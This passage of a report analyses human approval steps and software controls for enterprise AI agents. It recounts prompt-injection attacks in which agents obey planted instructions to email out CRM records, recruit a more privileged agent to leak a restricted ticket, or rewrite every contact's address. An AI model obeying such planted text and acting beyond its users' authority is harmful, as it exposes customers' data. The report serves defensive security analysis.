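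Authority depends on the action as well as the person. A customer can confirm new dates for her own holiday, but she can't authorise a discount for herself or access to someone else's booking. Someone other than the customer therefore needs to approve some of a public chat agent's actions. Atlassian's *Execution modes in Request Resolver* describes a supervised mode in which an agent that handles support requests seeks approval from members of the support team. Creatio, which sells CRM software, lets a company choose between "self-confirmation" by whoever is chatting with the agent and "delegated approval". The default is delegated approval, which is safer for an agent that talks to strangers.

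### The employee who confirms "send reply"

Suppose the replica asks an employee to confirm "Send reply to customer" without showing her the fifty Salesforce records in the message. She has the authority to approve the email, it hasn't been sent yet, and she can refuse. But she confirms without knowing that the agent will send out those records. Her confirmation counts as approval only if the request shows whatever would make the action harmful. For an email, this means at least the recipient, the text and any attachments.

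Products vary in how much they show users when asking for approval. Workato's *User confirmation* describes agents that display the function they are about to call and the values they will pass to it. Workato is mainly concerned with accidental errors, such as a model updating the wrong one of two tickets mentioned in a conversation, but the same display would also reveal a stranger's address in the recipient field.

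Glean, which sells an AI assistant for workplaces, opens an editable preview for some actions when the user clicks "Allow". Google and Microsoft tools that create documents, emails or spreadsheets run without a preview as soon as the user clicks "Allow". The user can edit the result afterwards, which is fine for a draft but not for an email that has already been sent. Glean also groups several actions from one request into a single review, which can still count as approval if the reviewer sees each action and can refuse it.

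The step still meets the definition if the employee could have read the fifty records but clicked without looking, because the four conditions describe how the step works, not how well people judge what they see.

### The inbox agent that runs at night

An email that reaches the replica at three in the morning starts a run with no user in the session. Nobody is there to answer a confirmation in a chat window, so the company has to choose between letting the agent act and making it wait.

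In Glean's interactive sessions, the user must by default approve each action that writes something, but a separate setting lets background and scheduled agents carry out such actions automatically. The same company could therefore require approval in an employee's chat but not for an agent that runs overnight.

Creatio's *Set up tool confirmation* describes a platform that pauses the agent and sends the request to a reviewer. The tool runs only if the reviewer approves. If the reviewer refuses or doesn't answer in time, the agent continues without running the tool, so a legitimate reply may wait until morning or never go out. Treating silence as consent would avoid the delay, but an attacker could then trigger the tool by writing at night, when reviewers are unlikely to answer.

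### Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio has a setting called "Ask the end user before running" for workflows that a maker adds to an agent as tools. According to Microsoft's *Add Copilot Studio workflows as tools to agents*, the default is "No", so there is no approval step unless the maker changes the setting. The same document recommends confirmation in sensitive or regulated fields and for changes made on the user's behalf.

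Turning on the confirmation setting may not be enough. The agent's maker can write the confirmation message, so an employee might see the full details of an email or only "Shall I send the reply?" Confirmation also happens in the chat with the end user, which suits an employee chat but not a public chat or an inbox agent.

Microsoft (2026) described a stronger control in a roadmap entry of September 1, 2026. A maker can require approval for a particular tool, and the platform then pauses each call to that tool and describes what the agent intends to do. Microsoft gives sending emails, closing tickets and processing payments as examples, and stresses that the control works independently of the agent's instructions. It planned to make the feature generally available that month, though the entry still listed it as in development.

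The person can deny the call, approve it, or approve the tool for the rest of the session. The last option turns approval back into permission, because later calls to the tool need no new request. An employee might approve the email tool for a session because the first message is harmless. If the agent then reads a document with planted instructions, its next email would go out without another request. Requests appear in the channel where the company has deployed the agent, such as Teams, which again leaves unclear who would respond to a request from an agent started by an event.

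Agent flows are more promising for an inbox agent. A flow is an automation that runs a set sequence of steps, by itself or as part of an agent's work. Microsoft's "Human in the loop" connector adds approval stages to a flow. A related feature, the request for information, pauses the flow and emails questions to designated reviewers. Neither needs a user in the session. But the maker has to build the step into the flow, and it covers only actions inside that flow. If the agent also has its own email tool, it can send a message without going through the approval stage.

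Gomez (2026), in *Copilot Studio*, describes another recent addition, hooks, which Microsoft released in preview at the end of September. A hook can run a workflow before every tool call, and the workflow can block the call. Hooks work only for agents that run on the GitHub Copilot harness. The platform runs the hook every time, so the model can't skip it. But the hook is still an automatic rule unless the workflow asks a person to decide.

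### Agentforce

Salesforce says that since PipeLeak, Agentforce agents ask for confirmation by default before they send email. If the request shows the recipient and the contents, an employee reviewing a lead could notice that customer data is about to be sent to a stranger.

The new default would not have stopped SalesBleed, because there was no email to confirm. Approval steps apply to tool calls, so a company that relies on them must also close the channels that work without one, such as images and DNS lookups.

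Salesforce also requires confirmation in Agentforce Coworker, an assistant that can create and change CRM records. According to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*, it acts with the current user's permissions but checks them only after the user confirms. An employee can therefore confirm a change she isn't permitted to make, and the permission check then has to stop it. In Agentforce Vibes, a developer tool, automatic approval of write operations is off by default. Salesforce's *Permissions and Safety* explains that if a developer turns it on, destructive operations such as deletion still need approval unless the developer changes that too.

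A company can require human approval for some of an agent's operations without requiring it for all of them. Capsule's Naor Paz rejected Salesforce's advice to put a human in the loop, telling VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." But in the replica, requiring approval only for emails to outside addresses would stop the run in which a stranger asks for the CRM, without delaying the buyer's invoice complaint, which goes to a colleague. VentureBeat recommends human approval of external communications as an interim control.

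Paz's objection is stronger for an agent that answers customers all day, because nearly all its emails go outside the company. The narrower rule is also awkward to build when settings apply to a whole tool. In Copilot Studio, a maker could try conditional approvals, a Microsoft preview feature that can skip an approval stage when certain conditions are met.

### ServiceNow

Companies use ServiceNow's platform to run IT support and other internal services, and the people who build agents on it choose an execution mode for each tool. ServiceNow's *Add a record operation to an AI agent* explains that a supervised tool requires input from a person while it runs and an autonomous one doesn't. The choice applies to looking up records as well as creating, changing and deleting them, so a builder can require a person's input before the model reads any confidential data. ServiceNow's *Add tools and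 information to an AI agent* recommends supervised mode for sensitive or critical actions.

ServiceNow's defaults are more cautious than Copilot Studio's. Its *AiAgent*, a reference for developers who configure agents in code, calls the two modes "copilot" and "autopilot", which appear to correspond to supervised and autonomous. Tools and workflows that combine several agents are in copilot mode by default. However, the reference's complete example sets all three of its tools to autopilot, including one that writes to a database. Administrators also have a single property that makes whole workflows autonomous, regardless of individual tool settings. ServiceNow says this property is off by default.

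For runs with no user present, ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* lets a company name a "support user" to review and authorise the agent's work. The flow pauses until that person responds, and ServiceNow tells customers to choose someone who meets the agent's security criteria. This nearly meets all four conditions if the support user sees each action, not only a request to let the agent run.

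### AppOmni's test of agents that recruit each other

In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security for business software, published a study of Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello found that an attacker could turn an agent with little power against its user by getting it to recruit a more powerful one.

Costello placed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One agent reads IT incident tickets and summarises them. The other can read, create and update records in a large group of tables. He also created an account with few rights, which could file tickets but not read anyone else's. The attack then went as follows:

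1. The low-privileged user filed a ticket. Its description told any agent that read it to copy the contents of another, restricted ticket into this one, and to get help from other agents if necessary.
2. The administrator had the first agent process the ticket, which is an ordinary thing to do.
3. The first agent followed the planted text. It couldn't update records itself, so the platform found the second agent, which could.
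4. The text of the restricted ticket appeared in the low-privileged user's own ticket, where that user could read it.

AppOmni calls this a second-order prompt injection because the attacker stores the instruction in a record, and it takes effect when someone else's agent later reads it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email record contents out of a system with outgoing mail enabled. The study does not report how many attempts failed.

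The agents could do this because, by default, they run with the rights of the person who started the interaction. That person was an administrator with nearly all rights, while the person who wrote the ticket had almost none. The administrator's presence therefore made the attack worse.

Three defaults made the recruitment possible. The standard language models supported it, and the platform grouped agents in the same channel into one team and made each published agent visible to the other agents on its team. The Hacker News reported that attackers could exploit ServiceNow's default configurations.

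It is less clear whether the lack of approval was also a default. AppOmni states that these attacks succeed only when tools run fully autonomously, but ServiceNow's developer reference gives copilot as the standard mode for a tool. The ready-made agents may have come with autonomous tools, or Costello may have set them up that way. The study doesn't establish which. The difference matters because, if the agents came with autonomous tools, a customer could be exposed without having decided to remove the approval step.

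ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and revised its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow also emailed customers but left the feature on by default. Each part of the behaviour can fairly be called intended, since agents are supposed to cooperate and to use the rights of the person they work for. The combined result is much harder to defend, because a user read a ticket that the access rules were supposed to keep from him.

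Costello told AdExchanger that the only fix was to put a human in the loop, and he conceded that this would undercut the automation. He also wanted recruitment to be off by default. His own study suggests that human approval isn't the only fix. It recommends supervised mode for tools that change records or send email, but also separating agents into small teams, so that a ticket reader can't call on an agent with wide powers. AppOmni says separation greatly reduces the possible damage but doesn't remove the risk. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product, also recommends monitoring.

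### What the AI Agent Index records

A buyer would find it hard to learn from public records how much human approval an enterprise agent involves. The AI Agent Index, hosted by MIT, covers AI agents and their safety features. Its ServiceNow entry, *AI Agents*, puts agents built on the platform at autonomy level 4, which it describes as "agent seeks user approval to continue", but elsewhere it says only that such an agent "can seek" approval.

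The second wording is more accurate because the maker can set any tool to run autonomously. Two companies could use the same ServiceNow product, one with a person approving every change and the other with no human approval, and both would match the entry.

The entry's field for emergency stops repeats a sentence about the agent showing some of its reasoning and sources, but describes no way to stop the agent. The index's researchers found no published safety evaluations or outside tests of ServiceNow's agents, though the company may have run tests that it never published. The entry lists AppOmni's study under known incidents, with a note that it is risk research, not an incident report.

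## How the absence of approval changes the risk

Zenity's replica had no approval step, and it gave away its data. But it also had an inbox open to everyone, a model that obeyed strangers, a login that could open customer records, and an email tool that accepted any recipient. Changing any one of these might have prevented the loss, so it isn't obvious that the missing approval step deserves most of the blame. The argument that it does goes like this:

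1. Strangers can put text in front of the agent.
2. The model will obey some of that text.
3. The agent can reach valuable data and has a way to send it out.
4. Nobody sees the action before it takes effect.
5. So each obeyed injection becomes a loss, which a competent approver would often have stopped.

Tests leave little doubt that current models follow some injected instructions, in anywhere from well under 1% of attempts to most of them, but the rest of the argument is less certain.

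### How many agents strangers can reach

Strangers can send text to an agent that reads a customer service inbox, because customers have to be able to write to it. The published counts of exposed agents include only those with a chat page that anyone can open, so they don't measure exposure through an inbox.

Zenity presented its attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a summary its researchers released that week, reports that they had found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* puts the number at over 3,000.

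Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon* explains how such a search works. Copilot Studio creates a demonstration web page for each agent, and the addresses of these pages follow a pattern. Zenity's software tries likely addresses, and the platform's response shows whether an agent exists there and whether it requires a login. The company has found tens of thousands of agents this way, though many may be closed to outsiders. Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It* describes a second method, which uses a search engine that indexes links between websites to find agents that companies have embedded in their own pages. This method turned up about 5,000 demonstration pages, some of which may lead to agents that require a login or no longer work.

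These counts don't show how many agents resemble the replica, because a scan of chat pages can't detect whether an incoming email also starts the agent. They also don't show how many agents act without approval or hold anything worth stealing. The scan established only that anyone could talk to the agents, although Mitchell passed on a warning from Zenity that more than 3,500 "remain wide open to similar prompt injections". An attacker gains very little by taking over an agent that has no tools and answers questions from a public price list. Zenity Labs itself points out that finding a public agent is not evidence of a vulnerability, but its researchers did find a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company in one agent.

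The number of open chat pages may be falling, because Microsoft has made a login the default for Copilot Studio agents, which used to be public. Microsoft (2026) still lists agents that require no authentication among the misconfigurations security teams should search for. A login keeps strangers out of a chat, but it doesn't stop them from emailing an inbox or submitting a web form. Zenity also used ordinary search engine queries to find hundreds of public forms designed to let outsiders create customer service cases in Salesforce.

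### What attackers have done so far

Strangers can reach many agents, but Google told SecurityWeek in August 2025 that attackers rarely used prompt injection in practice, and that most work on it was academic research into hypothetical attacks. The company then searched for real attacks itself.

In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots, each covering two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, used the Gemini model to assess whether each suspicious passage fitted the page around it, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches came from articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, requests to summarise a page in a certain way, and instructions telling AI agents to stay away. A small number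 were attempts to steal data, and the one that Google shows looks like an experiment by the site's author. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of pages, so the growth may be from a very small base. But the company expects the scale and sophistication of such attacks to increase, because agents have become more valuable targets and attackers are automating their work.

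The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint noticed the same injection templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) also traces most of the injections on thousands of web pages to a few recurring templates. Organised attackers would produce that pattern, but so would many website owners copying the same example from a blog.

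We can't learn much from this about inbox agents, because an attacker reaches a company's agent by sending an email or filling in a form, and neither appears in an archive of public web pages. Companies that run the platforms are better placed to know about such attacks, but they don't always disclose what they know. Salesforce declined to tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had abused the ForcedLeak flaw before the company fixed it.

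Criminals have stolen CRM data in bulk, but the best-documented thefts used other methods. Mitchell describes two from August 2025. In one, attackers pretended to be from human resources or IT and obtained data from a CRM platform used by Workday, a business software company. In the other, attackers tricked administrators at Google into installing a malicious version of a Salesforce tool for moving data. In 2026, Salesforce warned customers that a group was scanning their public websites for guest accounts with excessive permissions. ITPro's *Salesforce issues customer alert as ShinyHunters group claims Experience Cloud breach* explains that these accounts can let outsiders query the CRM without logging in. The group claimed to have taken data from about 400 websites, though it has reason to exaggerate.

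In June 2026, an intruder breached Klue, a market intelligence company whose software connects to its customers' sales systems. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that the intruder used those connections to reach data in Salesforce and other platforms, and that the victims included several security vendors.

Attackers who can query a CRM through an overly permissive guest setting have little reason to email instructions to an agent that may not obey them. This helps explain why so much of the evidence about agents comes from researchers. It also suggests that observed attacks are rare partly because easier methods still work, and could become more common once those methods stop working. The low number of observed attacks is not evidence that an attack on a badly designed agent would fail.

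These thefts also show that software normally acts without approval. Klue's customers did not approve each read of their Salesforce data, and would not have wanted to. Companies accept this because an ordinary integration keeps doing what its programmer wrote, unless someone steals its access. An agent's next action depends on what it reads, such as the latest email, so its owner is much less able to predict what it will do with its standing permission.

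Another weakness of the evidence about enterprise agents is that much of it comes from companies that sell protection and test agents they built themselves. Such tests can show that a flaw is real, but not how many companies have built agents like the ones tested.

### Harm without an outbound channel

VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* claims that most production agents combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, because that combination makes agents useful. The article gives no count, but the claim is plausible for agents that deal with customers, and less so for the many that only answer employees' questions about holiday allowances.

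An attacker may not need the agent to send anything out. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes an attack on Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, that began with instructions planted in a customer service case through a public form. When a sales representative later asked Einstein about open cases, it followed those instructions and changed the email address of every contact in the CRM to one the attacker controlled. The company's staff would then have sent email meant for customers to the attacker. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the flaw on July 11, 2025.

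The argument's third step should therefore be broader. The agent must be able to reach something valuable and either send it out or change it in a way that benefits the attacker.

The Einstein attack also illustrates the fourth step, that nobody sees the action before it happens. The representative was at the keyboard, but the assistant changed the contacts without asking for approval. Whether this step holds depends on how a company configures its agent. It held for the replica. It should no longer hold for Agentforce's emails if Salesforce's new default works as described, and it need not hold for a ServiceNow agent whose tools run in supervised mode.

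### From obeyed instructions to losses

Suppose an attacker makes *n* attempts on an agent. Let *p* be the probability that the model obeys an attempt in a way that would cause a loss, and let *c* be the share of those harmful actions that an approver catches. A single attempt then causes a loss with probability p(1 − c), and all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ. The chance of at least one loss is

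1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

If each malicious email has a 1% chance of making the model take a harmful action and the attacker sends 100, the chance of a loss is 63% with no approver. An approver who catches half of the harmful actions reduces it to 39%, and one who catches 90% reduces it to 10%.

Since *p* and 1 − *c* are multiplied, an approver who catches 90% of harmful actions reduces risk as much as a model that is redirected one-tenth as often. The differences between models are often larger than that. A company that moves its agent from one of the weakest models to one of the strongest may therefore reduce its risk more than it would by adding an approval step, without paying a reviewer. By this measure, the lack of approval is one of several causes of the risk.

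Repeated attempts can also get past an approver who only refuses harmful actions. At *c* = 0.9, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails instead of 100 again has a 63% chance of success. But a refusal also reveals the attack, which stays hidden when the model silently fails to obey. If the company responds to the first refusal by pausing the agent and shutting the attacker out, the attacker succeeds only if the approver misses the first harmful action the model attempts. The chance of a loss is then (1 − *c*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ), which never exceeds 1 − *c*, no matter how many emails the attacker sends.

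| Emails sent | Harmful actions the approver catches | Chance of a loss if the company ignores refusals | Chance of a loss if it stops the attack after one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 63% | 63% |
| 100 | Half | 39% | 32% |
| 100 | Nine in ten | 10% | 6% |
| 1,000 | None | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | Half | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000 | Nine in ten | 63% | 10% |

Much of the value of approval depends on what the company does after a refusal. If a clerk clicks "Deny" and moves on to the next request, the attacker can try again. Blocking the sender's address is not enough either, because the attacker can get a new one for free.

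These figures assume that attempts are independent and that *p* and *c* stay constant, but neither assumption is quite right. In Anthropic's tests, a single attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The formula therefore predicts a 38% chance of success within fifteen attempts, but the measured figure was 20%. A likely reason is that some situations are easy to exploit and others resist repeated attacks, so further attempts on the same target add less than the formula predicts. However, an attacker who learns from the agent's replies could raise *p* over time. The approver's judgments are probably linked too, since someone who has accepted one odd-looking email will be more inclined to accept a similar one.

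### Why approval helps more against bulk extraction

Zenity started with no knowledge of the replica's configuration and obtained its customer records with four emails, each of which the agent answered by email. With an approval step on outgoing mail, the attack would have worked only if the approver let all four replies through. If an approver catches half of such messages, the chance that all four get through is 1 in 16. If the approver catches nine in ten, the chance is 1 in 10,000. An attacker who guessed the names of the file and the tools could skip the first two emails, which would raise the chances to 1 in 4 and 1 in 100.

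The effect is greater for a whole database. At 50 records per email, extracting the smaller of the two CRM databases in Salesforce's research would take about 580 emails. Even an approver who notices only one harmful email in a hundred would have a 99.7% chance of catching at least one of them. On average, that would happen after about a hundred emails, when some 5,000 records had already gone. Without an approver, nothing in the agent's run would stop it from sending the other 24,000.

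This extra protection doesn't apply when an attacker wants data that fits in one email, such as the fifty largest accounts, because the approver has only one chance to stop that email.

### Speed and the time to detection

The replica replied to Zenity within seconds. An attacker who gets answers that fast can test dozens of wordings in an afternoon and keep the ones that work. If a person has to approve each answer, the same tests could take days, and an employee would see every strange message.

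Speed also affects how much an attacker can take before anyone notices. Suppose an agent sends one email a minute and leaks 50 new records in each. It would leak 3,000 records in an hour and 24,000 in an eight-hour night, which is most of the smaller Salesforce test database. A real attack would be slower, but the loss would still grow every hour that nobody checked.

An employee with the same login could leak the same records, but probably not as fast. Kayne McGladrey, a senior member of the engineering association IEEE, told VentureBeat that companies are copying human accounts to agents, which then use far more of the permissions than a person would, partly because of their speed and scale. A sales manager may be entitled to open 20,000 customer accounts but open only thirty in a week, so the unused access caused little concern when only the manager used the login.

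Without approval, a company has to discover any loss afterwards, usually from its logs, which are sometimes incomplete. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025, Copilot Studio failed to log four kinds of administrative change to agents, including changes to sharing and authentication. Microsoft restored the logging by October 5, but it later became unreliable again for two of the four kinds and was still unreliable when Datadog published in March 2026.

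These logging gaps affect changes to an agent's settings, not the emails it sends. If someone removed an agent's login requirement, the security team might find no record of the change. Better monitoring software can't make up for a missing log entry, but an approval step on outgoing email doesn't depend on the log.

Even a perfect log would only help the company to limit a disclosure, because nobody can recall records that have already reached a stranger.

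### Whether people would catch harmful requests

The least certain number in the formula is *c*. Zenity, Tenable and Capsule didn't require approval for the harmful action in their tests, so their results show what happens when *c* is zero, but not how high *c* could be.

The usual objection to relying on human approval is that people approve by habit. If a clerk received 1,000 approval requests a day and one in 10,000 was harmful, she would see a harmful one about once every two working weeks, after accepting nearly 10,000 legitimate requests. She would probably read it less carefully than she read the first.

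The approval rate is a poor measure of this problem. In the clerk's queue, a perfect approver would approve 99.99% of requests and a person who never read anything would approve 100%, so a very high rate could come from either. To measure *c*, a company would have to add fake harmful requests to the queue and count how many its staff refuse. Many companies already run similar tests on their employees with fake phishing emails.

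The answer would also depend on what the attacker asks for. Dozens of complete customer records going to an outside address, or a holiday that costs nothing, should look wrong to almost anyone who reads the message. The customer who politely asks for other firms' renewal dates is a harder case, because the agent's reply would read like good service and an approver would have to know that she isn't entitled to see those dates. Attackers can adapt by asking for less at a time and making the reply look routine, so the *c* that a company measures with crude fake requests may be too optimistic.

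A second objection is that an approval request may omit information the approver needs. For example, "Send reply to customer?" does not show the reply. An attacker may also be able to make a request misleading by influencing the text that the approver reads.

Approval requests that arrive one at a time can mislead an approver even when each is complete and accurate. VentureBeat describes research by Capsule on attacks that split their instructions across several harmless-looking messages, so that each message passes inspection and only the whole sequence reveals the aim. The article discusses automatic filters that check each message separately, but an approver who sees one action at a time has the same problem. She might approve a customer lookup, a summary and a reply without seeing that the reply is going to a different customer from the one looked up. It helps to put the approval step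 at the end, just before the message is sent, and to show the recipient and full contents on the same screen.

A weak approval step can also make a company careless elsewhere. Suppose an approver catches half of all harmful actions, and the company, reassured, gives the agent a login that can access twice as many accounts. Half as many attacks succeed, but each can take up to twice as much. The expected loss is roughly unchanged, and the company now also pays for the approver's time.

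### The dispute over approval and automation

Some of the researchers who found these flaws doubt that approval is practical. Naor Paz of Capsule objected to approving every operation, calling the result "just a human clicking through the agent's actions." Aaron Costello of AppOmni told AdExchanger that only a human in the loop would fix the behaviour he had found in ServiceNow, but he conceded the same drawback.

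By contrast, Mitchell quotes David Villalon, who heads the AI agent company Maisa, warning that the convenience of having no human in the loop "becomes a catastrophic vulnerability when security fails." Villalon and Paz could both be right, because removing people can make an agent useful and also remove the last chance to stop it. The practical question is how many actions need a person's approval.

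If an agent like the replica handles 1,000 emails a day, it makes about 3,000 calls, because each run searches the account-owners file, fetches records from Salesforce and emails the representative. If a person has to approve every call and each approval takes 20 seconds, the approvals take 16 hours and 40 minutes a day, which is more than two full-time employees' work. Those employees could probably route the emails themselves in the same time, so Paz is right about this version of approval.

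If only outgoing emails need approval, the number of requests falls to 1,000 a day, and reviewing them takes about five and a half hours, which is still most of a working day. But the replica normally writes to colleagues. If 2% of its emails go to outside addresses and only those need approval, an approver gets 20 requests a day. She can spend a minute on each and finish in 20 minutes, while the replica sends the other 980 emails without her approval.

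If an agent answers customers directly, reviewing every outside email for a minute would again take 16 hours and 40 minutes. The company would have to narrow the rule, for example to emails that go to an address missing from the customer's record or that contain data about more than one customer. If that covers 3% of the emails, the approver has 30 requests and half an hour's work. The percentages here are only illustrations, and a company would need to check its own mail for the real ones. Ordinary software would have to apply the rule, because if the model decided which of its own actions were risky, a prompt injection could make it classify all of them as safe.

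Approvers may also make better decisions when they get fewer requests. Suppose an approver who has to review every action catches half of the harmful ones. A narrower rule sends her only 95% of the harmful actions, but she catches 90% of those, or about 86% overall. In the earlier example with 100 emails, this lowers the chance of a loss from 39% to about 14%. Asking for approval less often could therefore make the agent safer as well as more useful, provided that attention improves that much when the queue is shorter.

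The weak point in this calculation is the 95%, which is only reliable if the actions that the rule misses are random. An attacker who understands the rule will aim for exactly those actions. A rule about outside emails wouldn't have stopped the attack on Einstein, because the harmful action was a change to contact records inside the CRM. The company would need a second rule for bulk changes to customer data. That rule should rarely disrupt normal work, since an agent rarely needs to rewrite every contact's email address at once.

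## Controls that work without a person

A rule that decides which emails an approver must see is already a software control. Software can also block an action outright, at any hour and in a fraction of a second. Some of these controls estimate whether a message or action is malicious, and can be wrong. Others enforce a fixed limit, such as a list of permitted recipients, which holds however the attacker words the email.

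### Filters on incoming text

An input filter, usually a classifier, scores each message for signs of prompt injection, and the platform drops messages that score too high before they reach the agent's model. Microsoft's Copilot Studio has built-in filters for attacks that a user types and attacks that arrive in outside content, so the person building the agent doesn't have to set anything up.

The filter harms honest customers when it blocks their messages by mistake. If it wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary mail, an agent that is sent 1,000 ordinary emails a day will miss ten of them. These errors may go unnoticed because no one monitors the inbox.

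Zenity believes that Microsoft's April 2025 fix put the specific attack emails Zenity had used on a block list. It compares this to antivirus software, where adding one more sample to a deny list doesn't solve the problem of malware. But Zenity's evidence is that its old emails stopped working, which would also happen if Microsoft had installed a filter that recognises many wordings.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) says that filters help because an attacker has to deceive both the filter and the agent's model, but that no filter of this kind can guarantee to stop every attack. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that testers get past most filters and similar safeguards when they tailor their attacks to a particular defence.

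People disagree about how much this matters. Willison (2025) disputes the argument, made in The Economist, that AI engineers should work like Victorian bridge builders, who built in extra strength because they couldn't trust their iron. He objects that an attacker will look for the weak spot, and that in application security "99% is a failing grade".

A filter that catches 99% of attacks would greatly reduce the risk if its misses were random, but they probably aren't. In the earlier example, each malicious email had a 1% chance of causing a loss, and 100 emails gave a 63% chance of at least one. With random misses, the filter would reduce that to about 1%, and the attacker would need 10,000 emails to get back to 63%. But a wording that passes once will probably pass again, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it, perhaps against every company with the same filter. Willison is right that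 a filter can't be the only defence, although a company would be foolish to switch one off.

### Checks on each tool call

Another kind of check examines the agent's next action rather than the text it has read. Microsoft began previewing one for Copilot Studio in September 2025, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Copilot Studio Adds Near Real Time Security Controls for AI Agents* (2025). The customer connects a security service, either Microsoft Defender, another vendor's product or its own program. Before each tool call, Copilot Studio sends this service the tool's name and inputs, the recent conversation, the results of earlier calls and the model's stated reason for choosing the tool. The service then responds with "allow" or "block".

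An automated check of a specific action before it takes effect comes close to human approval. Microsoft's guide for developers gives the example of an email to a customer with a second address hidden in the BCC field. The service blocks the email because that address, which a hurried clerk could easily overlook, breaks the company's rules.

In January 2026, Microsoft's Defender researchers described how Defender would handle three attacks:

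- A stranger's email tells the finance agent to search its knowledge source for unrelated confidential information. Defender blocks the search, so the agent never retrieves the data.
- A malicious insider plants instructions in a shared document. The agent reads a confidential file that the insider can't open, and Defender blocks the email that would have sent it out.
- An attacker questions a public support chatbot about its tools. Defender detects the probing and blocks the tool calls that result from it.

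The chatbot could still name its tools in the chat, because a chat reply isn't a tool call. The replica can send out such a list only through its email tool, so a check on that tool might prevent both the discovery of its tools and theft.

Microsoft does not report Defender's detection rate or how many legitimate actions it blocks by mistake. Defender's assessment of each action's intent and destination is still an estimate, but it uses far more information than an input filter has.

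The security provider's service has one second to answer. If it doesn't, the tool runs because "the agent assumes approval and continues," according to Microsoft's announcement. During an outage at the provider, every connected agent therefore keeps running without the check.

Administrators can choose to block the query when the service fails, but the default is to allow it. Microsoft's documentation is unclear about how far the stricter setting reaches. The set-up guide says that it covers late answers as well as errors, but a note on the same page says that the tool always runs if no answer arrives within one second. A company that relies on the setting should test it with a service designed never to answer. Letting the call through makes some sense in a chat, where a user is waiting. An email can wait a minute, so blocking would be a better default for incoming email.

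If a check only raises an alert, the company has to deal with the damage afterwards. In ShareLeak, Microsoft's safety system flagged the request but didn't stop the data from being sent out, and Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* lists detection without blocking among the platform's weaknesses. Defender can also block without alerting the security team. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, if an administrator hasn't connected Defender to Microsoft 365, it still blocks suspicious calls but its alerts don't appear in the team's portal. This is a much less serious failure, but an attacker can keep trying without anyone knowing.

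The check also reduces privacy, because the company has to share prompts, chat history and tool inputs with the provider and can't choose which of them to send. The provider may also store them in another region. Copilot Studio skips the check for classic agents, the older type without a generative orchestrator.

### Limits on senders, records and recipients

A fixed limit doesn't depend on recognising an attack. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. The replica's Salesforce login is an example.

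Zenity's main advice to agent makers is to list the exact email addresses that can trigger the agent. A stranger's email then never reaches the model, so the attack cannot proceed. This restriction does not hinder an agent that serves thirty colleagues, but it would stop a customer service agent from answering new customers and anyone who writes from a new address. McKinsey's agent, for example, existed to take on new clients. The list also depends on knowing who really sent an email. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that mail servers can check for forged senders, but an attacker who has broken into a customer's mailbox would pass that check.

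The company can instead limit which records a tool returns. Ordinary software matches the sender to an account, and the Salesforce tool returns only that account's records. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar limit for a furniture retailer's chatbot, which should either ask customers to log in before it acts on an order or have no access to other customers' data during the session. An injected instruction can still make the model request the whole CRM, but the tool will return only one company's records or nothing.

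This limit also handles the customer who politely asks for other firms' renewal dates, and nobody has to decide whether her email was an attack. Building it takes more work than choosing a connector from a list, and a parent company's request about its subsidiaries would have to go to a person. The tool should also leave out internal fields, such as a score for how likely the customer is to leave.

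A volume limit has to apply to the total records retrieved per run and per day. Tenable's limit applied to each call, so the agent made more calls. With a cap of five records per run, extracting the smaller of Salesforce's two test databases would take over 5,800 emails instead of about 580. If normal work needs 1,000 records a day and the daily cap is 1,500, an attacker can take about 500 a day without disrupting legitimate requests. Extracting the same database would then take 58 days, which gives the company time to notice. But an attacker could extract the fifty largest accounts with only ten emails, so a cap protects the most valuable records less than the rest.

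The last limit is on which addresses the agent can write to. It suits the replica unusually well because the replica's job is to write to colleagues.

Administrators can set some limits for every maker at once. Adversa AI recommends connector-level data policies, which let an administrator decide what makers may connect to an agent. The evidence for all these limits comes from how the software works, since nobody appears to have measured them on a low-code agent under attack. That evidence is reasonably good for a rule as simple as a list of recipients, provided the rule covers every field and every tool that can send a message.

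### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

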